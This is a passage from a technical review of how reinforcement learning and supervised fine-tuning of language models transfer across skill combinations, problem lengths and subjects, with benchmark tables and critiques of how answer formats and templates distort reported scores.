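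Trainers can also give partial credit when a model never fully succeeds at a task. Sun and colleagues trained a model on a family of programming puzzles that it had never solved in 128 attempts each. They first rewarded a program for each test it passed, and later only if it passed them all. The model learned to solve the whole family, but the same method failed on a harder family.

*Select and Improve* (2026) gives a cleaner test of whether a few combinations are enough to start with. Its models practised chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When the SFT data included two-part chains, RLVR substantially improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without them, RLVR on the same long chains achieved nothing, even though the model could solve the individual parts. The test chains were longer than the SFT examples, so the model hadn't just memorised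 a third task. The paper acknowledges a tension with the more optimistic result of Yuan and colleagues but doesn't resolve it. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' model occasionally combined functions correctly at the start of training, which would have given RLVR something to reinforce.

The benefit also appears with ordinary mathematics problems. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) joined existing problems so that the second depends on the first. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3, which is 7. They call this sum *X*, replace a 1 in the second problem with *Y*, and add that *Y* is 6 less than *X*. The final answer is still that of the second problem, but the solver can't legitimately reach it without solving the first.

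After training on two-step compositions, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69.4% of three-step ones, compared with 40.3% for a model trained on the original problems. Three larger models gained between 10 and 27 points. Training on two unlinked problems placed side by side gave worse results on standard tests than training on the originals. So the improvement on those tests came from having to use one answer in the next problem, and not merely from reading longer questions. Since the model trained on the original problems still solved 40.3% of the three-step ones, a pretrained model can already chain problems to some extent, and practice mostly makes it more reliable. The problems state the link between their parts explicitly, which makes them joined modules in the sense of *RL Grokking Recipe*, so they are not evidence that practice helps a model invent a missing step.

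### When a part is missing

If a model fails to combine two skills, it may have been weak at one of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* largely rules out this explanation by using very easy steps. A single-step task might be to insert 4 into a list at a given position, while a composed task might be to insert 4, delete the first item, insert 5 elsewhere, and report the final list.

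Training on single steps gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. A model trained on the sequences improved at them and also handled single steps about as well as a model trained on single steps. The contrast was greatest in tasks where the solution splits into branches whose results the model must later combine. In these tasks, the model trained on single steps was almost perfect at them, but its score on the whole task fell quickly to near zero as the problems grew. In a small trial with software tools, training on requests that needed one tool call likewise didn't carry over well to requests that needed several.

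The researchers then gave the model trained on composed tasks some problems that needed a skill it hadn't practised, such as arranging points in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a formal data structure. Its scores rose only modestly. To do well, the model therefore needed practice both on the individual skills and on combining them.

These studies support the second explanation better than the first. Models trained on some combinations can often produce others from the same parts, provided they have learned all the parts. None of the studies classifies combinations as structural or strategic independently of its results, so it remains unclear how much that distinction adds. The studies also all concern procedures that a model can write out step by step. Combining two memorised facts may be harder, because the model must first retrieve both.

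### Why longer problems are a separate difficulty

A network trained to add numbers can be almost perfect on sums of the lengths in its training data and fail completely on slightly longer ones, even though a longer sum only repeats a familiar step for more columns.

Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, it will complete 30 steps without a mistake only 74% of the time. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* proves a more general bound:

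*probability of failure* ≤ *C* · *ε*

Here *ε* is the error rate on single steps, averaged over the training distribution. The factor *C* measures how well the single-step examples cover the situations that arise in the long task. It is at least the number of steps, and larger if the long task leads to situations that were rare in training. With 30 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is at least 30%. If the long task reaches situations that never occurred in training, there is no bound, and a model could get every training example right and still fail the long task.

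Accumulated errors cause a gradual decline, so they can't explain a sudden collapse. A transformer also needs information about the position of each symbol, and positions beyond the longest training example may be new to it. The usual way of writing sums adds to the difficulty, because the model has to write the leftmost digit first and that digit can depend on a carry from the far right. For example, the answer to 4,999 + 5,000 begins with a 9, but the answer to 4,999 + 5,001 begins with a 1. A model trained only on short sums may have learned to look ahead two columns instead of following the carry however far it goes.

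Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations correspond to computations that transformers can learn easily. Ordinary addition has no obvious short program, partly because lining up the digits requires arithmetic on their positions. A much simpler program works if the answer is written starting with the last digit and each digit has a marker for its column. Changes like these greatly improved performance on longer sums.

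The conjecture is useful because it ties length generalisation to a problem's format as well as its subject. But it is unproven, and failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

In string experiments by Ni and colleagues, networks pretrained on strings of five and six symbols scored 0% on strings of seven. Networks trained to apply an operation once and twice also scored 0% when they had to apply it three times. RLVR helped in neither case. Networks also failed to generalise from longer strings to shorter ones, but part of this failure was due to the answer format. When pretraining included some short strings, the networks got most of the symbols right but added the wrong number of padding symbols, so an exact-match grader marked the answers wrong.

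### Separating length from structure

Many tests of combination also make the problem longer. The three-step problems in *Composition-RL*, for example, add one step to a familiar chain. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separate combination from length using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 4, 3, 2 and 2 to reach 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. A puzzle's length is its number of inputs, and its structure is the arrangement of operations. The researchers criticise earlier work, including that of Yuan and colleagues, for treating composition as only a chain of steps.

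Park and colleagues first had to correct a bias in the usual way of generating puzzles. A program that picks expressions at random can produce the pattern *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* in 120 ways but *A* / (*B* − *C* / *D*) in only one. A model would do better on the first pattern partly because it was more common in training. They therefore chose the pattern first and then looked for numbers to fit it, so that all patterns appeared about equally often.

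To test the effect of length alone, they trained models with RLVR on puzzles with three and four numbers and tested them on puzzles with more. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 68% of the five-number puzzles and 41% of the six-number ones at least once in 32 attempts. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 75% and 45%. Both did far better than Ni and colleagues' networks, which failed completely, although 32 attempts is generous and these models had already seen plenty of arithmetic in pretraining.

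To test structure alone, the researchers removed the pattern *A* / *B* + *C* and every four-number pattern that extends it from the training data. The trained model still learned to solve puzzles with these patterns. The base model could already write such expressions but very rarely used them in the right puzzle, so training seems to have taught it when to use them. The result also fits the idea that models need some practice at combining skills, since all the remaining puzzles in the training set required it.

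Among expressions of the same length, accuracy depended heavily on structure. When the last operation was a division, the smallest model's expressions were correct 88% of the time if the four numbers were split evenly between the two sides, 77% if three were on the left and 61% if three were on the right. The classic puzzle of making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 shows why having three numbers on the right is hard. The solution is 8 / (3 − 8 / 3), and a model that writes from left to right has to write "8 /" before it has written the divisor that makes this step useful. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same three structures was 91%, 83% and 80%, so most of this disadvantage disappeared with size.

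## Does training on one subject improve others?

RLVR is much harder to use in medicine or law than in mathematics and programming, because programs can check few of the answers in those fields. If training on mathematics improved reasoning in general, developers could train models on subjects where answers are easy to check and expect them to improve in the others.

### Eighteen models and their base models

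*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two ways. The researchers first took 18 published models that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning and compared each with its base model on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance. On average, scores rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

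The models varied widely around these averages. In the subjects they were trained on, ten improved and eight got worse, with changes from −26 to +30 points. In other subjects, six improved and twelve got worse, with changes from −28 to +24 points and a median change of about −2.5. Three models lost more than 23 points each, and without them the average would be a gain of 1.3 points.

Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming, while those trained only on programming gained 9.5 points in programming and 15.4 in mathematics. But models trained on either subject or both lost an average of 0.3 points in the knowledge-intensive subjects. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to mathematics and programming both proceeding by definite steps, whereas a legal question may require someone to weigh conflicting evidence.

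They also tried to measure how similar the subjects are, which is what Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements lacked. One language model solved 1,470 of the benchmark problems, and another labelled each step of its reasoning as planning, setting up, carrying out an operation, checking and so on. Hu and colleagues then compared subjects using the Jeffreys divergence:

*J* = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

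Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of steps of type *i* in the two subjects, so *J* is zero when the shares are identical. *J* was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive subjects, and 0.69 between programming and the knowledge-intensive subjects. This fits the pattern of transfer. But the average divergence between two knowledge-intensive benchmarks was 0.19, about the same as between mathematics and programming, and Hu and colleagues found little transfer between those benchmarks, so the measure isn't yet good enough to predict transfer.

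Training on knowledge-intensive material seemed to raise scores by an average of 21.4 points in mathematics and 12.2 in programming. Yet both models trained on finance did worse than their base models on most of the mathematics tests. The large average gain in mathematics must come from other models, such as one trained to follow instructions, whose AIME score rose from 2.9% to 56.2%. Published models can differ from their base models in several ways, so it is hard to tell which part of the training caused such a large gain.

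### One subject at a time

To remove these differences, Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times from the same starting point, on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive subjects. The base model could already write long chains of thought. Training on mathematics raised its scores in mathematics by 3.1 points and lowered them elsewhere by 1.8. None of the three models improved significantly outside its own field overall. Some of the individual scores, in percent, were:

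| Test | Base model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on programming | Trained on knowledge-intensive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
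| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Training on mathematics slightly raised the HumanEval score, while training on programming lowered the GSM8K score. In the last three rows, all three models improved on PubMedQA and got worse on MedQA and FinBench, whatever they had been trained on. The cause is probably something the three runs had in common, such as a change in how the model writes its answers. The model trained on knowledge-intensive questions got significantly worse in its own field, although its reward rose by 71% during training. "Knowledge-intensive" may be too broad a label to count as one subject.

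Longer training on mathematics widened the gap. After 100 steps the model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 in other subjects, and after 1,200 steps it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5. But training on mathematics does not always lower scores in other subjects. When Hu and colleagues trained a different base model, from the Llama family, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

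### When the grader cannot read the answer

The answer-format effect can be written as a formula. Suppose the grader can extract an answer from a share *r* of the responses, and a share *a* of those answers is correct. Then:

*score* = *r* × *a*

If *a* stays at 70% after training but *r* falls from 95% to 40% because the model has started to end its responses differently, the score falls from 66.5% to 28% without any loss of knowledge.

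A score well below chance can suggest that a model failed to give readable answers, rather than that it lost knowledge. PubMedQA asks questions about medical research that have the answer yes, no or maybe, so random guesses would score about 33%. The finance model Fino1-8B scored 12.8%, down from its base model's 32.6%. (The text of *Breaking Barriers* gives these scores as 1.28% and 3.26%, but its full table shows that the decimal points are misplaced.) If the model had only forgotten medical knowledge, it should still have scored about 33%. It is much more likely that it often gave no answer the grader could read, or ran out of space before reaching one. The fall therefore can't be read as a change in medical reasoning, and the base model's score was already no better than guessing.

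Other scores are more extreme. A model called Skywork-o1 fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, a test of whether a statement agrees with a table. Random guessing would score about 50%, so if the model did at least that well on the answers the grader could read, the grader could read at most about 14% of its answers. Unreadable answers can also produce apparent gains. A model pretrained specially for programming went from 0.5% to 76.8% on MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, after reinforcement learning, though it could almost certainly write simple programs before.

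These are the same three models that lost more than 23 points outside their own subjects. The programming model improved on six of the nine benchmarks outside programming. But the average counts every question equally, and a fall from 61.7% to 17.5% on LegalBench, where many questions have only two possible answers, outweighed those gains. The average loss of 3.19 points is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning damages reasoning in other subjects.

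*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a model's score can depend on the template, the fixed text that surrounds each question and sets out how to respond. The researchers used RLVR to train a model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The same trained model scored 73.2% with the template from its training and 1.8% with the usual template for its family of models.

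This sensitivity makes their main result harder to interpret. Training on mathematics raised a 7-billion-parameter base model's average on puzzles from 9.1% to 24.1% and lowered its average in programming from 67.5% to 60.6%. Most of the gain came from zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. The base model's score on these rose from 0.3% to 21.5%, but a version already fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 31.5% before training on mathematics and slightly less after it. The base model may therefore mostly have learned to give its answer in the required form. The knights and knaves puzzles are better evidence of transfer, because training on mathematics raised the scores of both versions, from 17.9% to 26.7% for the base model and from 10.1% to 25.0% for the fine-tuned one.

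The loss in programming is just as uneven. The base model's score rose by 12 points on HumanEval and fell by 26 on MBPP, although both tests consist of short Python tasks. MBPP scores depend heavily on the template. The base model trained on puzzles scored 3.0% with one template and 64.4% with another. But the instruction-tuned version got worse on both tests, by 5 and 9 points, so some of the loss may be real.

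A study of transfer should therefore report *r* before and after training. The accuracy of the readable answers isn't enough, because a model may give readable answers mainly to easy questions. People, or another model, can read a sample of full responses to recover the intended answers. Researchers can also try several templates and compare the models using the best template for each. The most informative control would be a third model, trained to use the same format on questions too easy to teach it anything else. The skill has transferred only to the extent that the trained model outperforms this control.

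### Common subjects and rare ones

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took some precautions against this problem. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects at a time. They continued each run until scores levelled off, so that the model had finished learning the format. They found much the same pattern at both sizes.

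Training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, programming and science. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) improved substantially only with training on the same kind of task. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three subjects are common in pretraining text, so the model already has abilities in them that training on almost anything can bring out.

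The researchers inferred this from their results and general knowledge of pretraining, but difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Training on other subjects readily improved scores on easy mathematics and programming tests, but it helped much less on AIME and a hard programming benchmark. Some of the hardest tests were in the rarer subjects. Training on harder problems also transferred worse to easy tests. When the researchers kept mainly the difficult mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.9 points higher on AIME but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval than after training on the full mixture.

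These results are more optimistic than Hu and colleagues', perhaps because the models had been trained differently beforehand. Cheng and colleagues used models that had only been pretrained. RLVR on any subject might teach such a model to work through a problem before answering, which would help in many subjects. Hu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model could already do that, so it had less to gain from training on an unrelated subject.

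### Evoked or acquired ability

Logic puzzles don't teach a model new mathematics, so if practising them improves its mathematics, they most likely drew out ability it already had but seldom used. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which even random or wrong rewards improved reasoning, mainly in the Qwen family of models. But if scores in a subject rise only after training on that subject, the model may have learned something new.

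The usual test for telling these apart is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

*pass@k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. If training only made existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with the trained model when given enough attempts, but it should stay behind if training added an ability.

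Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models catch up with their trained versions when given enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues found the same on AIME with their 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on all six subjects. Its base model caught up at 64 attempts. Their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested. On zebra puzzles, the trained models of both sizes solved problems that their base models could not. The smaller trained model scored 39.4%, while three models of the same size that other developers had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less.

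These results suggest that RLVR can do both, but pass@*k* is an imperfect test, partly because it depends on how much randomness the researchers allow in the attempts. A base model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts will look as if it can't solve it at all. It may also guess a right answer, particularly on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. And a base model that never writes a readable answer will fail however many attempts it gets, so learning a format can look like acquiring an ability. This is a particular worry with zebra puzzles, because Li and colleagues' base model did much worse on them than its instruction-tuned version.

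A better test would show the base model worked examples in the required format before counting its attempts. Experimenters who control the pretraining data, as Ni and colleagues did with their strings, can go further and exclude an ability from that data entirely.

### Procedures and tools

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers for *Reasoning Gym*. To measure transfer within a category such as algebra, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several tasks in the category and tested it on another that they had held back. Scores on these 50-problem tests rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms and 6.3 in arithmetic, but by only 2.0 points, or one problem, in cognition.

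Transfer between categories was often larger. Training on algorithms raised scores in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9%, and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised the score on an unseen game from 0% to only 3.3%, yet improved algebra by 21.8 points. Because the model learned so little about games, the gain in algebra more likely came from existing ability that the training brought out, or from better presentation of answers, than from skills learned in games. Stojanovski and colleagues left the bonus for good formatting out of their reported accuracy, but better formatting could still raise accuracy if an unreadable answer counts as wrong.

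They also tested whether training on their algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks improved scores on two established benchmarks. A Qwen model's score on MATH, a large set of competition problems, rose by 9.7 points and a Llama model's by 1.1. On GSM8K, both models gained 0.5 points, which is less than the standard error.

Learning to use a tool might transfer more easily than learning a subject. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, gave a model a Python interpreter and trained it only on mathematics problems. It could then write a short program to calculate, for example, the pressures of gases in a chemical reaction. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.6% on questions from many subjects, compared with 60.4% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model without the tool. Access to the interpreter didn't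 help by itself, since the instruction-tuned model scored only 52.3% when it had the tool but not the training.

Physics and chemistry questions often need a calculation, which is the identical element they share with the training task. Chen and colleagues also report improvement in philosophy, where a program is less obviously useful. Learning the format may account for some of the improvement, because the training explicitly rewarded well-formed tool calls and final answers. In a run that started from a model with only pretraining, the formatting score rose from 0.3 to 1.0. A model that started with instruction tuning had less to learn about format, so it is better for measuring transfer.

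### From games to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play against themselves at noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. The training included no mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks, most of them mathematical, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, and training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%.

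Liu and colleagues found examples in the model's reasoning of three habits that could have carried over from the games, which were taking cases one by one, calculating expected values and recognising patterns. Transfer is plausible, since a poker player who works out the average gain from a bet is doing mathematics. But the model had only been pretrained, and almost any reinforcement learning might have brought out some of the mathematical ability it already had. An instruction-tuned Llama model gained only 2.0 points from the same games. Liu and colleagues report that a model already trained for reasoning still benefited, though, so bringing out existing ability may not be the whole explanation.

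Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, make a similar claim about a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. They trained it on Snake, in which two snakes compete for apples on a grid, and on a game of judging whether a pictured object has turned by 90° or 180°. It then improved more, on average across three tests of visual mathematics, than a model trained on mathematics did. Snake helped most with questions about coordinates, and the rotation game helped most with questions about angles and lengths.

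This match between game and question is good evidence that something specific transferred. But the prompts for Snake included mathematical advice, such as finding the nearest apple by its Manhattan distance (the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance). Xie and colleagues found that such instructions mattered for the gains in mathematics. So the model had been practising mathematics with coordinates, and the game training was more similar to mathematics than it first appears.

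Not every game has this effect. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) trained a model on small versions of Tetris and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The model improved at planning tasks and other games, but not at the school mathematics problems in GSM8K or at a benchmark of database queries. Perhaps these games have too little in common with mathematics, though Snake doesn't seem much more mathematical without the added advice about distances.

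*Stratagem* (2026), which modifies Liu and colleagues' method, compared training on one game with training on several. Training on several games gave the best result on six of nine benchmarks, with an advantage of 6.7 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC, another mathematics competition. The two tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so these advantages amount to two more correct answers on AIME and one more on AMC. The modified method also beat the original when both started from an instruction-tuned model, which makes it less likely that its advantage came from learning to follow instructions. Researchers could test how much the games themselves contribute by training the same model on the same games with random rewards and measuring how much its mathematics improves.

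## Does the training method decide what transfers?

Most of the experiments on transfer between subjects used reinforcement learning (RL). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has a worse reputation for transfer, which Chu and colleagues (2025) summed up in the title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Later experiments have tested this claim on harder tasks and under fairer conditions, and they support little of it as originally stated.

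### A card game with new rules

One of Chu and colleagues' tasks was General Points, a game similar to Countdown. The player gets four cards and must combine their values, using each once, to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Suppose the cards are 2, 3, 4 and a jack. Under the training rule, 10 + 2 + 3 × 4 is a solution. Under the test rule, the same combination gives 25, so the player needs a different one, such as 4 × (11 − 3 − 2). SFT models did well under the training rule but often failed under the test rule. Models trained with some SFT and then reinforcement learning did better under the test rule.

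In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the failures by running SFT on General Points and Sokoban. In Sokoban, the training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right, and the test prompts renamed them, for instance as the numbers 1 to 4. Success under the new rules usually rose briefly and then fell to almost zero as training went on. They then built "fake" tests, which stated a new rule in the prompt but graded answers by the old one. In Sokoban, and for one of the two models in General Points, success on the fake tests closely followed success under the training rules. In these cases the models could still play, but they had learned the shortcut of ignoring the sentence that stated the rule, because it had never changed in training, much as a network might learn to classify stars and moons by position.

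The researchers fixed this by varying that sentence between training examples, giving the four Sokoban moves random names and changing the values of the picture cards. SFT models then did much better under unseen rules, and their scores on the fake tests collapsed. On harder puzzles, with larger grids, a second box or a fifth card, models that had imitated a chain of thought did much better than models that had imitated only answers, which did badly. When the training data included both the varied sentence and chains of thought, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the two games.

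The experiment shows that SFT can pass on a general skill, but the chains of thought used as demonstrations came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same games with reinforcement learning.

### Mathematics taught by two methods

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on ordinary benchmarks. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, and used 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Two other copies learned by SFT from correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. That model can work with or without a long chain of thought, so one copy imitated long solutions and the other short ones. The scores, in percent, were:

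| Test | Base model | SFT, long solutions | SFT, short solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
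| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical examinations) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Huan and colleagues call the four tests after mathematics "other reasoning" and the last four "non-reasoning". To express transfer in one number, they define a Transferability Index. For a group *g* of benchmarks, they first average the relative gains:

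*ΔR(g)* = average over the group of (*new score* − *base score*) / *base score*

The index then compares this with the gain in mathematics:

*TI(g)* = 100 × *ΔR(g)* / *ΔR(mathematics)*

For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the relative gains in mathematics are 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, which average 176%. In other reasoning they are 35%, 37%, 511% and 7%, which average 148%. The index is therefore about 84, but the paper reports 79.6. It also gives this model's average score in other reasoning as 60.0%, although the four scores average 51.0%. For the SFT model, which imitated long solutions, the paper reports an index of 68.6, but the formula gives 86, slightly higher than the correct figure for the reinforcement learning model.

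But the index is a poor guide even when calculated correctly, because a very low base score inflates it, as with the 511% gain on ACPBench. Without that test, the index falls from 84 to 15 for reinforcement learning and from 86 to about −1 for SFT on long solutions. The base model's 10.7% on ACPBench is also suspiciously low, since random guessing would score higher unless each multiple-choice question has more than nine options. The base model probably often gave no answer that the grader could read, and all three kinds of training corrected this.

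A small gain in mathematics also inflates the index, because the index divides by that gain. The model that imitated short solutions improved by an average of only 18% in mathematics, so its index for other reasoning is 742. But its average gain in other reasoning was 134%, less than the 148% from reinforcement learning. For the same reason, its non-reasoning index is −250, compared with −41 for the model that imitated long solutions, even though the long-solution model lost more on those tests.

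Reinforcement learning raised all twelve individual scores. SFT on long solutions lowered seven, including the programming score, which reinforcement learning raised by 11 points. Some of these losses are doubtful. HaluEval questions are answered yes or no, so worse judgement of facts can't by itself explain a score of 2.3%. The drop in IFEval is more convincing because later work also found a drop, though a smaller one, under similar conditions.

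Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 published models. All nine SFT models in their main comparison had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. The two groups also had different starting points, which weakens this evidence. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, while all six reinforcement learning models started from models with only pretraining. Instruction-tuned models have more instruction-following ability to lose. The controlled experiment avoids this problem, so it deserves more weight than the survey.

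### Why learning from one's own attempts might do less damage

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is high wherever the given answer contains words the model would rarely have chosen, so training changes the model's style along with its mathematics. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already produces at least occasionally.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution *p* is from an old one *q*:

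*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *q*)

Suppose a base model writes a correct solution to some problem in its own style 30% of the time and in a teacher's style 0.1% of the time. Training it to always write the solution in its own style gives a *D* of ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2, while training it to always write the one in the teacher's style gives ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9. The model solves the problem either way, but the change is much larger with the teacher's style. Reinforcement learning will nearly always find the solution in the model's own style, whereas SFT on the teacher's text trains the model towards the teacher's.

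In *RL's Razor* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues found that models learning new tasks forgot more with SFT than with reinforcement learning, and that the greater forgetting accompanied a larger shift in the distribution of outputs. Huan and colleagues also measured a larger shift after SFT. On MATH-500, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after SFT on short solutions, and on IFEval it was 0.019 and 0.283. The reinforcement learning run had no explicit penalty for moving away from the base model. However, its learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, was a fiftieth of the rate for SFT, and this may account for some of the difference.

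The researchers also had the trained models write responses and checked how highly the base model would have ranked each word. The average change in rank was 0.98 after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after SFT on short solutions. In one example, the task was to write a resignation email to a boss. 14 words or word fragments had a different rank after reinforcement learning, compared with 158 after SFT. Many of the 158 were expressions such as "Wait" and "Hmm" that belong in a mathematical chain of thought.

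For a measure of changes inside the network, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. They recorded the activity in each layer, kept the two main directions, averaged over inputs and layers, and measured how far the average had moved:

| | Shift on mathematics | Shift on non-reasoning tasks | Average non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
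| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |
| SFT, long solutions | 19.2 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| SFT, short solutions | 21.4 | 113.7 | 29.0% |

These internal shifts don't explain the losses well. On non-reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning and SFT on long solutions moved the network almost equally far, but their scores differed by 32 points. SFT on short solutions moved it three times as far and did less damage. The direction of the change may matter more than its size, or two directions may be too few to capture the change.

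Keeping a model close to its starting point isn't enough either. Lin and colleagues added a mild constraint to SFT that did this. It helped with new rules, but less than varied prompts did, and it could slightly worsen performance on harder puzzles. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that SFT and reinforcement learning changed a similar share of a model's parameters, but reinforcement learning left the model with a more even balance of skills such as calculating, listing cases and recalling facts. Their study shares a researcher and a training set-up with Huan and colleagues', so it is not independent confirmation.

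### Stopping SFT too early

Huan and colleagues' SFT runs went through the training problems one and a half times. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that this was too short. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions, also from Qwen3-32B, and continued for eight epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). The scores below, in percent, are averages over three runs:

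| Test | Base model | After 20 steps | After one epoch (80 steps) | After eight epochs (640 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

After one epoch, SFT had greatly improved mathematics, slightly improved programming and science, and worsened instruction-following. A separate run planned to end after one epoch gave similar results, with a score of 54.3% on IFEval, the instruction-following test. These results alone would suggest that SFT transfers poorly. After eight epochs, however, the model beat its base model on all five tests, with gains of 17 points in programming and 22 in science.

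The early dip probably reflects unfinished responses rather than a temporary loss of knowledge. After 20 steps, the average response to a GPQA question had grown from about 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) to 23,300. The limit was 32,768, so many responses must have been cut off before reaching an answer. By the end of training, the average had fallen to 9,000. The model seems to have learned to write at length before it learned to bring its reasoning to a conclusion. A study that tests a model during such a dip may therefore mostly measure how often it fails to finish.

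Repeating examples worked better than adding new ones when the number of training steps was the same. Eight epochs on 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for one epoch on 20,000. Long training can still do harm, but Ren and colleagues saw broad losses only when they trained for 16 epochs at double the learning rate and never lowered it.

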